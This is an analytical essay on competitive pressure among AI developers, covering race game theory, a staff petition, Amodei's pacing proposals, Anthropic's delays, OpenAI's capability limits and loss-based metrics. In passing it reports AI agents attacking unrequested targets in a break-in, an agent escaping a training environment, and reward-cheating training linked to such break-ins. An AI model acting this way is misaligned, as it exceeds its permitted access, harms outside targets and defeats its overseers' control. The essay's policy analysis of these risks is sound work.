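A simple game shows why companies may rush even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies have equally good models. Each can hold its model back for two more months of testing or rush it out now. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first company, and the second faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
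| Company holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Company rushes | 4 | 1 |

If the rival waits, the company gets 4 by rushing and 3 by waiting. If the rival rushes, the company gets 1 by rushing and 0 by waiting. Rushing is better by 1 in both cases, so both companies rush and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had waited. This can happen even if both companies fully understand the danger.

A promise to hold back doesn't change the result, because each company still gains 1 by breaking it. A penalty makes rushing the worse choice if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds 1. A penalty slightly above 2 is enough if inspectors catch half of all breaches, but it has to exceed 20, five times the best payoff in the table, if they catch only one in twenty. Good inspection therefore matters as much as a large fine. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is unlikely to deter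 a large developer on its own, since the developer may earn far more by releasing first.

A reward for holding back works the same way. If customers, recruits or investors give a careful company an advantage worth more than 1, the company will hold back without any agreement. Amodei's strategy for Anthropic relies on such rewards.

In *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race in which each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, which avoids disaster with probability *s*. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e*, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

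If everyone knows that the leader is ahead by an amount *d*, and the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *d*. That gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It will stay behind as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.25, the leader can choose a level of 0.8, and the risk falls to 20%.

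Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can also increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut safety further. This suggests that companies could increase the danger by publishing how advanced their models are, although inspectors need some of the same information to enforce an agreement.

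Real companies differ from both models in ways that make restraint easier. They release new AI models every few weeks, so a company that rushes today can expect its rival to rush next time. In the two-company example, rushing gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round if the rival never holds back again. Restraint is then worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one in three and each company can see what the other did. This reasoning fails if a company thinks the next AI model could settle the race for good.

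An unsafe model can also hurt the company that built it, as when OpenAI had to halt training after the Hugging Face break-in. And many people inside these companies want to slow down, as a petition showed in July.

### The staff petition and Amodei's September essay

In June Anthropic suggested a "global coordination mechanism" to slow or pause AI development, loosely modeled on nuclear arms control. It said the leading developers would have to take part and show that they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

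The petition followed in late July. Its signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. By the time Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier companies had signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. A count on 28 July, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's and Google DeepMind's.

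Several signatories can influence release decisions, including Amodei; Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems; and Summer Yue, Meta's Director of Alignment and Risk, who is one of the two executives responsible for release decisions under Meta's framework. Mowshowitz noticed only one conspicuous absence, xAI.

The petition did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz considers this a strength, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or when to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, thought the wording much too soft. He argued that security measures and oversight would do little against an AI that could make itself superintelligent. If he is right, the petition's tools would help only if governments used them to stop development before such an AI existed.

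OpenAI's leaders were also considering a joint slowdown. Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reports that by 11 September Altman had used a company meeting to discuss a voluntary pause alongside rivals. The next day Amodei (2026) published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown a group of agents attacking targets that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet.

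He proposed three steps:

1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier company hosts them permanently, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during training.
2. Coordination among democracies. Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying compliance.

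The first step would make breaches easier to detect, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others. In his essay, Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also admits that, however long system cards and risk reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) highlights this admission in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

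The second step could conflict with competition law, which generally restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. One OpenAI employee who signed the petition raised the same problem. Such laws are there for a sound reason, since companies could use a safety agreement to protect their profits. A government could reduce that risk by setting the limits itself or supervising the talks.

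Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

According to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommended that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluation. The accord appears to be the September commitment in which six companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year. Auditors could make breaches more likely to be detected, but the commitment is only "morally binding" and carries no fine, so any penalty would have to come from customers, investors or staff.

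### What Anthropic held back in the autumn

In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. For the speed limit, he suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. He also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training runs and releases through a defined process.

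Amodei considered two ways to pace AI development. The government could limit the computing power that companies use for AI research, or block new models until their safeguards had caught up. He preferred the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology, Johnson reports.

Anthropic has voluntarily taken several steps in this direction. It has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it has delayed some of its own work.

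| Measure | What Anthropic is delaying | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Held launches | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | During further testing and work on monitoring and controls |
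| Waiting period | Use of each model that advances the frontier to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

News reports differed on what the six-week delay covered. Johnson applied it to the public release, while Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, presented the main news as a pause in releases. Lotz correctly reported a delay to pretraining. In a passage of the essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". The pause in launches is a separate measure with no fixed length.

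Amodei says that no incident prompted the training delay, and that Anthropic wanted better protection for the weights and better alignment before it trained a more capable model. Nothing obvious forced this delay, unlike the pauses after the summer's break-ins. The held launches are more direct evidence of deployment discipline, because Anthropic found that a safeguard fell short and changed its release plans. Outsiders would need the original launch dates and the classifier results to judge how much Anthropic gave up by holding the launches.

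A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the training delay is safety-washing. Anthropic might have recently finished pretraining one group of models and needed its computers for later training stages anyway. Records of computer use from November to January would help settle the question, and METR's embedded evaluators may be able to see them.

Even a genuine delay may achieve little. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's six-week delay will put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic has delayed only one training run, and its staff can keep researching better methods in the meantime.

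Lifland expects more from the waiting period. He estimates that a 14-day wait, if companies used it throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, but the reasoning behind them is plausible, since a waiting period slows each round of self-improvement and a single late training run does not.

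### OpenAI's proposed limits and Kaplan's reply

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise over time, but companies would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends competition, which it credits with driving progress, giving people choice and helping prevent a concentration of power. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

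The proposal leaves out most of what the two-company example would require. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify a penalty. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if other companies respond and the details follow, but the proposal does not yet set any rule that a company could break.

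Constantin reports that OpenAI halted training and tests of its strongest models in September after an agent escaped from a training environment, which the company said came "at a real competitive cost". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, finds it absurd that the head of one of the largest AI companies should complain about the speed of AI. Altman can slow OpenAI but not its rivals, so his complaint is consistent with wanting everyone to slow down, but also with wanting credit for a proposal that binds nobody.

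OpenAI contributed a possible way to measure progress. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported on 23 November that Jakub Pachocki had proposed industry limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower scores. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

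Under Pachocki's plan, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki published OpenAI's scores even though they would help competitors see where the company stood.

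Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing his company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses much of what makes models capable, because it depends only on pretraining and models learn to solve scientific problems and write code largely through the reinforcement learning that follows. Companies could also easily game a limit on loss, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

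Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* gives some idea of how large the first problem is. Among open-weight models with the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose 52% as fast over time as the scores of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a fixed limit on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies would put more effort into other methods once they could not improve pretraining.

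The third drawback Kaplan names is the most worrying. Anthropic suspects that reinforcement learning tasks that reward cheating contributed to its models' break-ins. A limit on loss alone could therefore encourage the kind of training that may already be making models misbehave. Companies could add limits on reinforcement learning or on overall ability, but several limits would be harder to agree on and check than one.

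Publishing loss could also create the danger that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman warned about, by showing each company how close its rivals are. The companies already compare released models on public benchmarks, so the extra danger comes mainly from publishing figures for unreleased models. An independent body could collect those figures in confidence and announce only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

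### Whether a race to the top can work

Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic is supposed to show that responsible practices are possible, then use competition for staff, customers and good publicity to make rivals adopt them. He does not mean a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom.

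There is some evidence that companies copy good practices. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and eleven other companies had one by March 2025. Anthropic released its own loss figures less than two weeks after OpenAI's appeared, so it does not always set the example. But bad practices spread too, including clauses that excuse a company because of its competitors.

The reasons for the summer's training pauses are harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI announced a pause and Anthropic said it didn't need one, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Anthropic may have followed OpenAI's example, or it may have been responding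 to break-ins by its own models, a problem both companies had. Its pause may also have begun before it said it didn't need one. Knowing the start date would show which explanation is better.

Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages other companies to adopt its safety practices but, by building leading models, also encourages them to race towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate, so rivals that match them would still be unsafe. He also worries that job candidates may praise whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

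In a footnote to the November essay, Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. That weakens the case for being first. Anthropic could let a rival lead by a few months and keep much of its influence, unless the most capable models are also essential for its safety research.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses rough odds to defend Anthropic's refusal to stop alone. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when somebody else does, and Anthropic has a 50% chance of being first, then staying in raises the overall chance from 60% to 70%. But this calculation leaves out Mowshowitz's objection that Anthropic's presence makes everybody hurry. If that lowers both figures by ten percentage points, the overall chance is 60%, the same as if Anthropic had dropped out.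 Nobody has a good estimate of how large that effect is.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long reducing the risk would take. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce it. Lifland thinks that making it very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that they are serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. Coordination among American companies could achieve a great deal if Amodei is right about the time needed, but could do little more than allow time to negotiate a treaty if Lifland is.

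### Regulatory capture and rivalry with China

Other critics think the leading companies want rules that will protect them from competition. According to the analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position. The concern is reasonable, since costly rules favour rich companies. Anthropic also faced a backlash in October over a leaked AI bill. The Next Web reported that the bill would have overridden some state laws and that Anthropic promised to revise the wording.

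Parts of Amodei's November proposal fit this theory poorly. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite. The waiting period would also restrict the leading companies first, because it applies to models significantly more capable than earlier ones, and a common limit on capability would let competitors catch up. Lawmakers could test Anthropic's sincerity by exempting small developers of weaker models from the expensive requirements and seeing whether it still supported the bill.

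The objection about China is stronger against long delays than short ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6–12 month lead, and less if Lifland is right that the training delay puts off new capabilities by only a few days. A 60- to 90-day wait before each new model could be used to improve the next would use up more of the lead, because it would recur with every model. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that America has room for reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as controls on advanced chips.

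Those controls could give American developers more time to be careful, but they could also make Beijing less willing to negotiate. In September the White House announced an incident-reporting hotline with China, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline would help after an accident but would not verify that anyone had slowed down. According to the analysis from Fudan University, a pause would have to include both countries to remain viable. Inspectors would need a way to detect large training runs in both. Otherwise each government would face the same choice as the two companies in the example, but would be much less likely to catch the other rushing.
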